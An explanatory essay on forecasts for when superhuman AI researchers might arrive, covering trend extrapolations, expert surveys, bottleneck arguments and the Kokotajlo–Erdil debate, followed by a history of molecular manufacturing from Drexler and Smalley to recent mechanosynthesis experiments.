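The model tracks "effective compute", which combines a company's computing power with how efficiently its software uses that power. As effective compute grows, AI gets better at writing code and helps people improve the software, which raises effective compute further. At some level AI becomes an "Automated Coder", meaning the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. To become a superhuman AI researcher, it also needs research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.

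Because nobody could say which time horizon an Automated Coder needs, the group added two other methods in August 2026, one based on revenue and one on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was then 2 and would have to reach 20. Since an uplift of 1 means no help, Kokotajlo expected the uplift minus 1 to double every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

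The three authors each weighed the methods differently and gave these overall forecasts for an Automated Coder, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

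The three forecasters used the same model and evidence, but the dates by which they thought a superhuman AI researcher was 90% likely to exist were forty years apart. Kokotajlo, who expected one soonest, put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%.

Less than three months later, METR published its study. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone must be speeding progress up by a factor of 1.7. METR's figures give roughly the same result if AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in a rate of 1.9. The forecasters all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. The group put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

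In August the group found that progress was at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, but in November it said that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true because AI's abilities were behind the scenario, while AI of a given ability seemed to be helping researchers more than the scenario had assumed.

The group tried several ways of extending the new figures:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
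|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | Median of February 2027 |

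Most of these five results use data from Anthropic, and some use METR's estimate directly, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent results would be. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. If the overall rate is 1.4 and AI accounts for half of the acceleration, the speed-up from AI is only 1.2.

The February 2027 date has another problem. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. To go from 4% to even odds, somebody who fully trusted the model would need findings from METR that were 24 times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it was not, and the evidence METR could publish is not that strong.

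Lifland and colleagues concluded, more reasonably, that the model was wrong, though they could not establish why. If the model was wrong, there is little reason to trust the few simulations that happened to match. The simpler extrapolations depend less on the model's other assumptions, and they point to the second half of 2027 or to 2028.

They are also very sensitive to how fast the speed-up has been growing. In one calculation, the group assumed that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. The excess over 1 therefore grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If it grows by the same factor again, the speed-up will be about 3.5 by May 2027. If the May 2026 figure was 1.5 instead, the speed-up will be only about 2. METR's range for November alone is much wider than the gap between 1.2 and 1.5.

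The report surprised people who follow AI closely. According to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Zvi was less surprised and changed his forecast less. In a later post, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a November debate about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%, and the researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20%.

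### Christiano's change of view

In 2023 Paul Christiano put the chance of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The forecast drew attention because he had long been among the more cautious people in this debate. He took the sceptical side of the bet with Yudkowsky about the Mathematical Olympiad. He also helped invent the method of training on human feedback that made ChatGPT possible, later led AI safety at the US government's main AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

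In November 2026, Paul Christiano saw a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He said that over the preceding weeks a "hypothetical risk at some point in the future" had become a severe risk within 6 to 12 months (quoted in Zvi, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He now wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their models secure.

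Christiano's estimate of one in three is close to the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range for AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028. It also means he thinks this probably will not happen within the year. His longer-term forecast is firmer. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he told a Toronto audience there was no evidence that progress would slow within four years, and that another ten years of progress was reasonably likely.

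Christiano's argument relies heavily on AI's progress in mathematics. In his lectures (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026), he predicted much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research "the way it already has maths". In his view, AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had. The following month, one of Anthropic's mathematicians announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, Mother Jones reported. Christiano argued that machine learning resembles mathematics in many ways, and that companies are putting far more money and effort into automating machine learning than into automating mathematics.

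The comparison is weakest in how the two fields test ideas. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so thousands of AI agents can try different approaches and discard the failures using little computing power. A new way of training a model may work in a small experiment but fail in a large one, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Christiano acknowledged that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power. Additional AI agents doing research would then have to share a limited supply of chips, as human researchers already do. The best answer available is METR's finding that no chip shortage was in sight for the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

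## Why do others expect it to take decades?

Most forecasters who expect superhuman AI to take decades think some part of the work will be hard to automate and will slow down the rest, so even very capable AI will change research, or the wider economy, slowly. Few of them deny that AI is improving quickly.

### The expert panel's dates

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose forecasts one or two years ahead have mostly been too low, also forecasts when longer-term developments will happen. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel's experts and superforecasters about AGI.

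The institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, and running the AI may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Physical jobs such as plumbing do not count, so this milestone is easier to reach than HLMI.

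The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The headline year of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. If we treat these medians as one person's forecast, that person would put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039 and 40% (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s.

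The question's wording also makes the date later. The AI must be on sale, and companies use their best models internally before selling them. More than half of the panellists must also agree that it is AGI, and experts could argue about that for years after somebody builds it.

The panel's slow short-range forecasts may partly explain its long timelines for AGI. The median expert gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. AI had already reached three hours, and getting to eight required only 1.4 more doublings, which would take until early 2027 even if each doubling took seven months. But the median superforecaster expected AI to reach eight hours in 2028 and still chose 2047 for AGI. Most of that 19-year gap must come from doubts about what happens after AI does well on benchmarks.

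The panel still expects AI to have large effects within the next few decades. The institute also asked how much AI would matter by 2040, using a scale from the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank at level 8 and another 35% that it would rank at level 9 or 10. Among people who answered the question twice, nine months apart, the average level rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts.

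Experts also disagree a great deal. In the panel's first surveys, Tetlock and Karger found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### One slow step

The main argument for a long wait is about bottlenecks. Suppose AI takes over a share *f* of some work and does it *s* times as fast as people, while people do the rest at their old speed. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

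1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, the remaining 10% still takes as long as before, so the job as a whole goes at most ten times as fast:

| Share of the work automated | AI works 10 times as fast | AI works instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

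Somebody can therefore accept that AI writes nearly all of a company's code and still expect its research to speed up only modestly.

People who expect superhuman AI soon can reply that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year. A bottleneck could delay superhuman AI by decades only if it made up a large share of the work and stayed slow while AI improved. If AI only doubled the speed of research, a forty-year wait would shrink to twenty.

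Companies can also reorganise their work to use less of whatever is scarce. If experiments are slow, for example, researchers can use AI to plan them more carefully and run fewer of them. The argument is therefore hard to judge in general, so we have to look at the particular steps that might be slow.

### What agents can do at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gave unusually detailed figures on how much of the company's own research AI agents could do. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

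Success rates varied widely by type of work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models for users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

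To illustrate the effect of such unevenness, suppose a researcher spends half the week monitoring training runs and half writing serving code. Suppose also that tasks agents complete take none of the researcher's time, and the rest take as long as before. The remaining work takes 0.5 × 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 48% of a week, so the researcher is about twice as fast. Raising the agents' success rate at monitoring from 79% to 100% would make the researcher 2.7 times as fast. Raising their success rate at serving code from 25% to 50% instead would help slightly more, making the researcher 2.8 times as fast.

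The real gain would be smaller, because people have to check what agents produce. OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" that they had to review closely, and work that looked finished sometimes needed substantial correction.

OpenAI's researchers were using agents far more than before, but its models were improving only a little faster. Each day in October, agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days per researcher, eleven times as much as in May. According to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI put the whole industry's gain since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate was only about 17% higher, though the two figures come from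 different versions of the index and cover different periods.

This is roughly what we would expect if the bottleneck argument is right. But most of the growth in agents' work came after May, and a new model takes months to develop, so some of the benefit may not have appeared yet. The success rates are also rising quickly, and nearly tripled in seven months on the longer tasks. OpenAI warned that some of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over, but that seems unlikely to explain all of it.

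People still supplied most of the important ideas. Researchers told OpenAI that every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra came from a person. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Another researcher still felt they were better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

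### How far behind is real work?

Naam compared benchmarks with the companies' own figures and found that AI was 80% reliable only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible assignments. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure.

These gaps sound decisive, but steady doubling closes them quickly. Naam himself notes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. Going from 16 minutes in October 2026 to a working month of 167 hours takes 9.3 doublings, so the date depends on how long each one takes:

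| Each doubling takes | AI reaches one-month tasks at 80% reliability |
|---|---|
| 3.5 months | Mid-2029 |
| 7 months | Early 2032 |
| 1 year | Early 2036 |
| 2 years | Mid-2045 |

Starting from the lower, real-world figure delays the one-month mark by less than three years if the benchmark's trend also holds for real work. Naam doubts that it does. He found that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark's trend implies. If the slower growth continues, it is much better evidence for a late date than the gap between the benchmark and real-world figures. But four months is a short period, and researchers may have given agents harder assignments as the agents improved.

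### Experiments, chips and electricity

If AI reduces the time spent thinking to almost nothing, nearly all of the remaining time will be spent waiting for experiments, whether that means growing cells or training a model.

Computing power is the scarce input for experiments in AI research. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's members or 30% of its computing power. If a team's output were proportional to its computing power, being willing to lose 30% would mean that agents make the team about 1.4 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.7). The gain is smaller if output grows more slowly than computing power. The same calculation for team members gives at most 1.7 times. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that staff would rather lose a given share of their colleagues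 than the same share of their computing power.

More chips would loosen this limit, and companies have bought them extraordinarily fast. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR had credited that acceleration mostly to AI. If Imas and Garicano are right, progress could slow when spending does. Mother Jones noted that nobody can be certain the money and computing power will keep growing as they have.

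Electricity supply takes longer to expand. New data centres need power, and power stations and transmission lines take years to plan and build. AI could help engineers design them, but crews would still have to build them. A forecaster who expects these limits to slow AI progress from around 2030 might reasonably give superhuman AI a fair chance of arriving before then and a much lower chance in each later year. This can put the forecaster's median arrival date decades away.

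The usual reply is that better software can substitute for more hardware. If a new training method gets the same result from half the computing power, a company can do as much with its existing chips as it previously could with twice as many. In Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus says, speaking personally, that such gains appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration.

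OpenAI has recorded its models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. By this measure, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had tested the models on little text. If the jump is real, it shows that a part of AI development can stall for years and then start moving again, but not how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

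### Work that is hard to check

Reinforcement learning suits programming because a model can practise millions of times in a few days on problems that are marked automatically. Nobody can train a model this way to choose a research question or manage a hospital, because the results take years to appear and people disagree about what counts as success.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks that are easy to verify. In their own project, CRUX, they had leading agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

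Thompson describes a similar result in *The five most important debates in AI right now*. In July 2026 an international team of scientists reported that agents could not tell when they had solved a problem adequately and did not abandon unpromising approaches. The team repeated the work in September with newer models and found much the same.

This may be the best argument for later dates, because it applies directly to the feedback loop that near-term forecasts depend on. If AI research needs good judgement and training does not supply it, AI could prove famous theorems and write nearly all the code while people still decided what to try next. But two months between tests is too short to show that the limit will last.

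Anthropic has some evidence that AI's judgement is improving. It collected cases in which one of its researchers had made a mistake and asked Claude what to do instead. Claude proposed a better direction than the researcher's about three times as often in 2026 as in 2024. However, a bad decision is easier to improve on than a typical one, and Anthropic chose only bad ones.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (Zvi, 2026) summarises a more general reply from Amodei, who thinks that skills AI learns on checkable tasks carry over to others. In February 2026 he was 90% sure that AI equivalent to a country of "geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years, and he said one reason it might not is that some work is hard to verify. Zvi mostly agreed, adding that many jobs that look impossible to check consist largely of parts a computer can check.

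Someone who stresses verification would expect AI to master mathematics before other fields, so AI's results on open-ended research over the next year or two should be more informative than further proofs.

### How fast can institutions change?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan mainly focus on what happens once very capable AI exists. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's abilities will.

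Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years, partly because of regulation and partly because new drugs can be dangerous. But they want to know what prevents researchers from doing more testing by computer simulation, and how regulators could work differently. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

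Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed the world over decades. They argued that in fields where mistakes can be dangerous, people adopt AI decades after its invention. One of their examples was a tool for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that performed much worse in hospitals than in its developer's tests.

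This is a good reason to expect hospitals and courts to change slowly, but it is little evidence of when superhuman AI will arrive. Somebody could agree with all of it and still expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2028. AI companies face few of the obstacles that hospitals do. At OpenAI, for example, the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from $1,500 to $2,400 between September and October 2026.

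People who fear an early intelligence explosion also doubt that superhuman AI would have to wait for institutions to adopt it. Christiano, who fears that AI could overthrow a government, imagines billions of agents that think much faster than people and outperform the best humans at almost everything. On this view, obstacles such as a hospital's purchasing rules would not slow the agents down. Kapoor and his co-authors call the belief that superintelligence would remove all such bottlenecks "technological determinism". They object that people who hold it dismiss questions about organisations and regulation as irrelevant before anyone has studied them.

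The two views conflict less than they appear to if AI's abilities level off near those of the best human experts, because such AI would still need customers, permits and trial results. If the feedback loop carries AI far beyond that level, the history of electricity is a much poorer guide to how long change will take.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In their November debate on Patel's podcast, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at 10–20% over the next three years.

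Erdil traced the difference to the idea of a "software-only singularity". Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better AI finds ways to use them more efficiently, which produces still better AI. If this cycle lasts long enough, the company might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the existing evidence was too weak to conclude that this was likely.

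Much depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra chips. Suppose AI gives a company a hundred times as much research labour but no new chips. If the speed of research is proportional to the square root of labour times chips, research becomes ten times faster. If the speed instead follows the harmonic mean of the two, in which the scarcer input counts for more, it does not quite double. If every idea takes a fixed amount of computing power to test, and the chips are already fully occupied, research does not speed up at all. No company has yet been in this position, so nobody has measured which of these is closest.

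Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, but thought it might take until 2028 or 2029. He expected progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot. Current AI needs far more data than a person to learn the same thing, and he expected that weakness to "melt away" as automated researchers worked on it. Erdil expected data to be one of the inputs that stayed scarce.

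Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed about more than Patel had expected. Both thought that even a 20% chance was high enough for society to need a serious plan. Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence for 2027. Erdil predicted that AI that year would be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

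Whether the explosion has happened by the start of 2029 will not settle which of them was the better forecaster. Someone who now trusts them equally, and takes Kokotajlo's probability as 50% and Erdil's as 20%, should become 71% confident in Kokotajlo if it happens. If it doesn't, they should become only 62% confident in Erdil, because Kokotajlo also gave that outcome nearly even odds.

### How late is a late date?

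Erdil has changed his view a lot. When Patel interviewed him and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu in 2025, the opening topic was that AGI would take another three decades. According to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the two had timelines of "2045+" and did not think an intelligence explosion was plausible. But they did expect the economy to eventually double every year or two.

In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Erdil recalled a November 2023 discussion in which he expected to wait about three times as long as Cotra, who expected to wait about three times as long as Kokotajlo. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform the economy, while Matthew Barnett expected it to take 10 to 15. Erdil's current median for full automation is 2040, only about 14 years away, which would have put him on Barnett's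 side.

It is also five years earlier than Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, which critics attacked as much too soon. Vinge's forecast of thirty years was bold in 1993, but the expert panel's forecast of 2050, only 24 years away, now counts as cautious. Aaronson allowed in 2008 that "near" could mean before 2300, and by that standard nearly everyone in the current debate holds a near-term view. When Amodei allowed up to ten years for his "country of geniuses", Zvi remarked that ten years had become a "long time".

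Very distant dates still appear in forecasts, but now more often in the tails than in the medians. If we again treat the panel's median answers as one expert's opinion, that expert sees a 20% chance that AGI will arrive between 2065 and 2100, and a 20% chance that it will not arrive this century.

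## How close is molecular manufacturing on its own?

Unlike AI, which forecasters can watch improve, molecular manufacturing showed very little visible progress for most of the forty years since Drexler's *Engines of Creation* appeared, and people who forecast it argued mainly about whether it was possible. The best experimental evidence on that question dates from 2025 and 2026. It supports Drexler on the basic chemistry but also shows that the chemistry is still far from a factory.

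### From reactive molecules to a factory

When chemists mix molecules in a flask, the molecules collide at random, and new bonds form wherever the molecules are most reactive. In the mechanosynthesis that Drexler proposed, a machine would control where each bond forms and keep the reactive molecule away from anywhere else it might react.

In Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*, this operation is the first stage of a factory small enough to fit on a desk. The smallest devices would bond molecules together to make tiny parts. Conveyors would carry those parts to larger devices, which would join them into larger parts, and so on up to products large enough to see and hold. Computers would control every step. The factory could make another factory, but it would contain no living cells or swarms of roaming robots.

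Drexler expected such a factory to be extremely productive because small parts move shorter distances. By his calculation, parts a million times smaller can repeat their motions a million times as often, so each kilogram of machinery produces a million times as much. According to a 2015 Open Philanthropy review, the targets in *Nanosystems* were for each device to perform more than a million operations a second and for a factory to assemble a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). The factories could double the amount of machinery in existence in the same time.

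The difficulty is building the first one, since its own parts would have to be atomically precise. Drexler still preferred to start with simple machines that assemble themselves in liquid from proteins or similar molecules such as DNA, as he had proposed in *Engines of Creation*. In a talk at a US Department of Energy workshop, Drexler (2015) described an early version that would work rather like a 3D printer. A tiny device would position a catalyst to activate one spot on the workpiece, and building blocks in the surrounding liquid would attach there.

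Other researchers prefer to start with microscopes that can move single atoms, which the recent experiments used. Of the experts Open Philanthropy interviewed, the physicist Richard Jones and the neurotechnologist Adam Marblestone agreed with Drexler that the liquid route was more promising, while Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, preferred microscopes.

### Smalley's objections

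Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. Smalley was also a leading advocate of the US government's nanotechnology programme. In a 2001 article in Scientific American, he argued that nobody could ever build an assembler. He wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", as quoted by the Foresight Institute.

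Smalley argued that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky. A chemical reaction involves the atoms around the one being moved, so an assembler would need several fingers to control them all at once. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too thick to all fit in the space. And an atom that had bonded to a finger might not come off in the right place.

Drexler answered in an open letter in 2003, and the two men continued the argument in Chemical & Engineering News. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces their letters. Drexler said that none of his designs had or needed such fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so a machine that positions the whole molecule doesn't have to hold each atom. If two molecules give the wrong product, engineers can change the angle, the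 molecules or the groups of atoms nearby, or build something else.

Smalley then made a better objection. He accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but pointed out that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. He thought that a robot arm pushing two molecules together in a vacuum would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

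Drexler had a good reply about materials, since chemists already make diamond and semiconductors without water by letting hot gases react on a surface. His reply about how many reactions would work was weaker. He calculated that, for well-chosen molecules, mechanical positioning would be about as reliable as switching in a computer. But even if that prediction holds for a few reactions, there may not be enough of them to build a factory, and only experiments could show how many there are.

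### A review and a roadmap

The official reviews reached much the same conclusion. Britain's Royal Society dismissed the idea because it had seen no evidence for such machines in the scientific literature. The US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) was more careful. Its committee, which was reviewing the national nanotechnology programme at Congress's request, chose to consider whether manufacturing systems could build complex, many-part products with molecular precision.

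According to Open Philanthropy, the National Academies committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but did not trust them as a forecast. It concluded that the range of possible reactions, the error rates, the speed and the efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It was also doubtful about using self-assembly to make complicated products. Its summary, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, warned that errors become more likely as complexity grows. The committee recommended funding experiments that would connect Drexler's theory to laboratory work.

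The Foresight Institute and Battelle, a research organisation, had already begun planning such work. Between 2005 and 2007 they led a project to chart the steps from existing laboratory techniques to atomically precise machines that can build atomically precise products. The participants listed in the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2007) came from universities and from national laboratories such as Oak Ridge and Brookhaven, and included Jones, who had criticised Drexler's ideas. *Nanotechnology Roadmap for Atomically Precise Manufacturing Now Available* (Peterson, 2008) announced the roadmap's release in January 2008.

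In 2015 the American government was spending more than $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort to develop molecular manufacturing.

### The dates people gave

Several people have nevertheless said when molecular manufacturing might arrive. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, took Drexler's side and named a decade. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall gave dates in an essay for the Foresight Institute. Chris Phoenix, who co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology to study the technology's risks, and Drexler each gave Open Philanthropy an estimate. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started in the early 2000s, had a plan with deadlines.

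| Who | Forecast or plan | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | Assemblers in 10 to 50 years | Open until 2036 |
| Kurzweil, 2003 | By the 2020s, molecular assembly helps to fight poverty, pollution and disease | Nothing of the kind so far |
| Nanofactory Collaboration | Many tools assembling structures in parallel by 2023, commercial factories by 2030 | First deadline missed |
| Hall | Early laboratory prototypes by 2030 or 2040, or in a decade with a major programme | Open, and no major programme |
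| Phoenix and Drexler, 2015 | Possibly within a decade, with substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed | Decade over, conditions not met |

Forecasts that depend on funding are hard to score. Hall reasonably asked how soon people would have landed on the Moon without the Apollo programme. Nobody can say that Phoenix and Drexler were wrong about a programme that never existed, but a forecast like theirs also can't be proved wrong until somebody funds the work.

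People disagree about whether money was the main problem. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that progress had stalled because scientists did not agree on whether the goal was feasible or how to reach it. Jones thought progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard.

The experience of the Nanofactory Collaboration supports Jones. The group planned to build with diamond, which is stiff and strong, and its theorists designed tools for placing pairs of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Moriarty led its only experimental team. Starting in 2008, the team spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few blurred images. When a microscope's tip loses its shape on silicon, researchers can often restore it by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it and move it back. The team gave up on diamond and had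 more success with silicon. The group had less money than it wanted, but diamond's hardness would have been an obstacle even with more funding.

### The inverted microscope

Freitas and Merkle, along with many others, now co-author papers on the experiments at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. The Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government have funded the work.

The company's main advance is a new way to use the scanning tunnelling microscope. An ordinary one moves a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a surface and measures the tiny electric current that crosses the gap. The current changes steeply with distance, so it reveals the positions of individual atoms. Researchers have also used these tips to move atoms since about 1990. But they rarely know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, and the arrangement can change during an experiment,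 which makes the tip a poor chemical tool.

Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed the usual roles of probe and surface. Their moving probe is a silicon pyramid with a flat, clean top tens of nanometres across, where the building happens. On the surface opposite it, they scatter tall molecules of a single design. Each upright molecule acts as a sharp tip that images the pyramid's top, and can then serve as a tool. In the first test, the researchers used these molecules to pull single hydrogen atoms off the silicon and succeeded in 27 of 28 trials.

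In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, reported adding atoms as well. The tool is a small cage of atoms with three legs that grip the surface. At the top of the cage, a germanium atom holds a pair of carbon atoms, and an iodine atom caps the pair so that it does not react too early. The team works in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero, and transfers a pair in this order:

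1. They remove two hydrogen atoms from the silicon with pulses of voltage, leaving two reactive spots.
2. They remove the iodine cap from a tool, well away from the building site, and line up the tool with the two spots.
3. They turn the voltage off, so that only mechanical movement can drive the reaction.
4. They bring the surfaces together and pull them apart again, going 50 trillionths of a metre closer each time and taking a new image after each attempt.
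5. Eventually the outer carbon atom bonds to the silicon. As the surfaces separate, the bond to the germanium breaks, and the carbon pair tips over and attaches to the second spot.
6. They move to a fresh tool, check the result and start on the next pair.

The team placed nine pairs, 18 carbon atoms in all, in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair to one that was already in place, which made a chain of four carbon atoms. To measure how reliable the steps were, they repeated each stage of building two such chains side by side:

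| Step | Successes | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Place a pair on an empty site | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying these yields gives about a 70% chance of completing all four steps without an error. The last step looks the hardest, but it was tried only 32 times, so its true yield could be anywhere from 68% to 93%. In nine of the 24 failures, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the silicon instead of leaving its carbon behind.

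A companion experiment shows how much depends on preparing the site. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same tool on bare silicon, without the protective layer of hydrogen. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 trials (54%), and in many of the others it tore out a silicon atom. The researchers then redesigned the tool to remove silicon on purpose, replacing its germanium atom with carbon and shortening its legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

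All of these results come from one company, which hopes to sell the technology and has not made its data public. The researchers also identify their products indirectly, by comparing images with simulations. But several kinds of evidence agree, and the team has repeated the main steps dozens or hundreds of times.

### What is left of Smalley's case

The experiments refute the fingers objection for the reactions the company has tried. One tool, touching the workpiece at one point, put carbon where the researchers wanted it and released it, without anything having to hold the surrounding atoms. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a newsletter about preserving people at low temperatures for future revival, concludes that fat and sticky fingers are design problems in these systems. Many of the newsletter's readers want this to be true because they are counting on molecular machines to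 repair them, but the conclusion is sound.

Smalley was also wrong to insist on a liquid. These reactions take place in a vacuum, between dry surfaces, with no enzyme.

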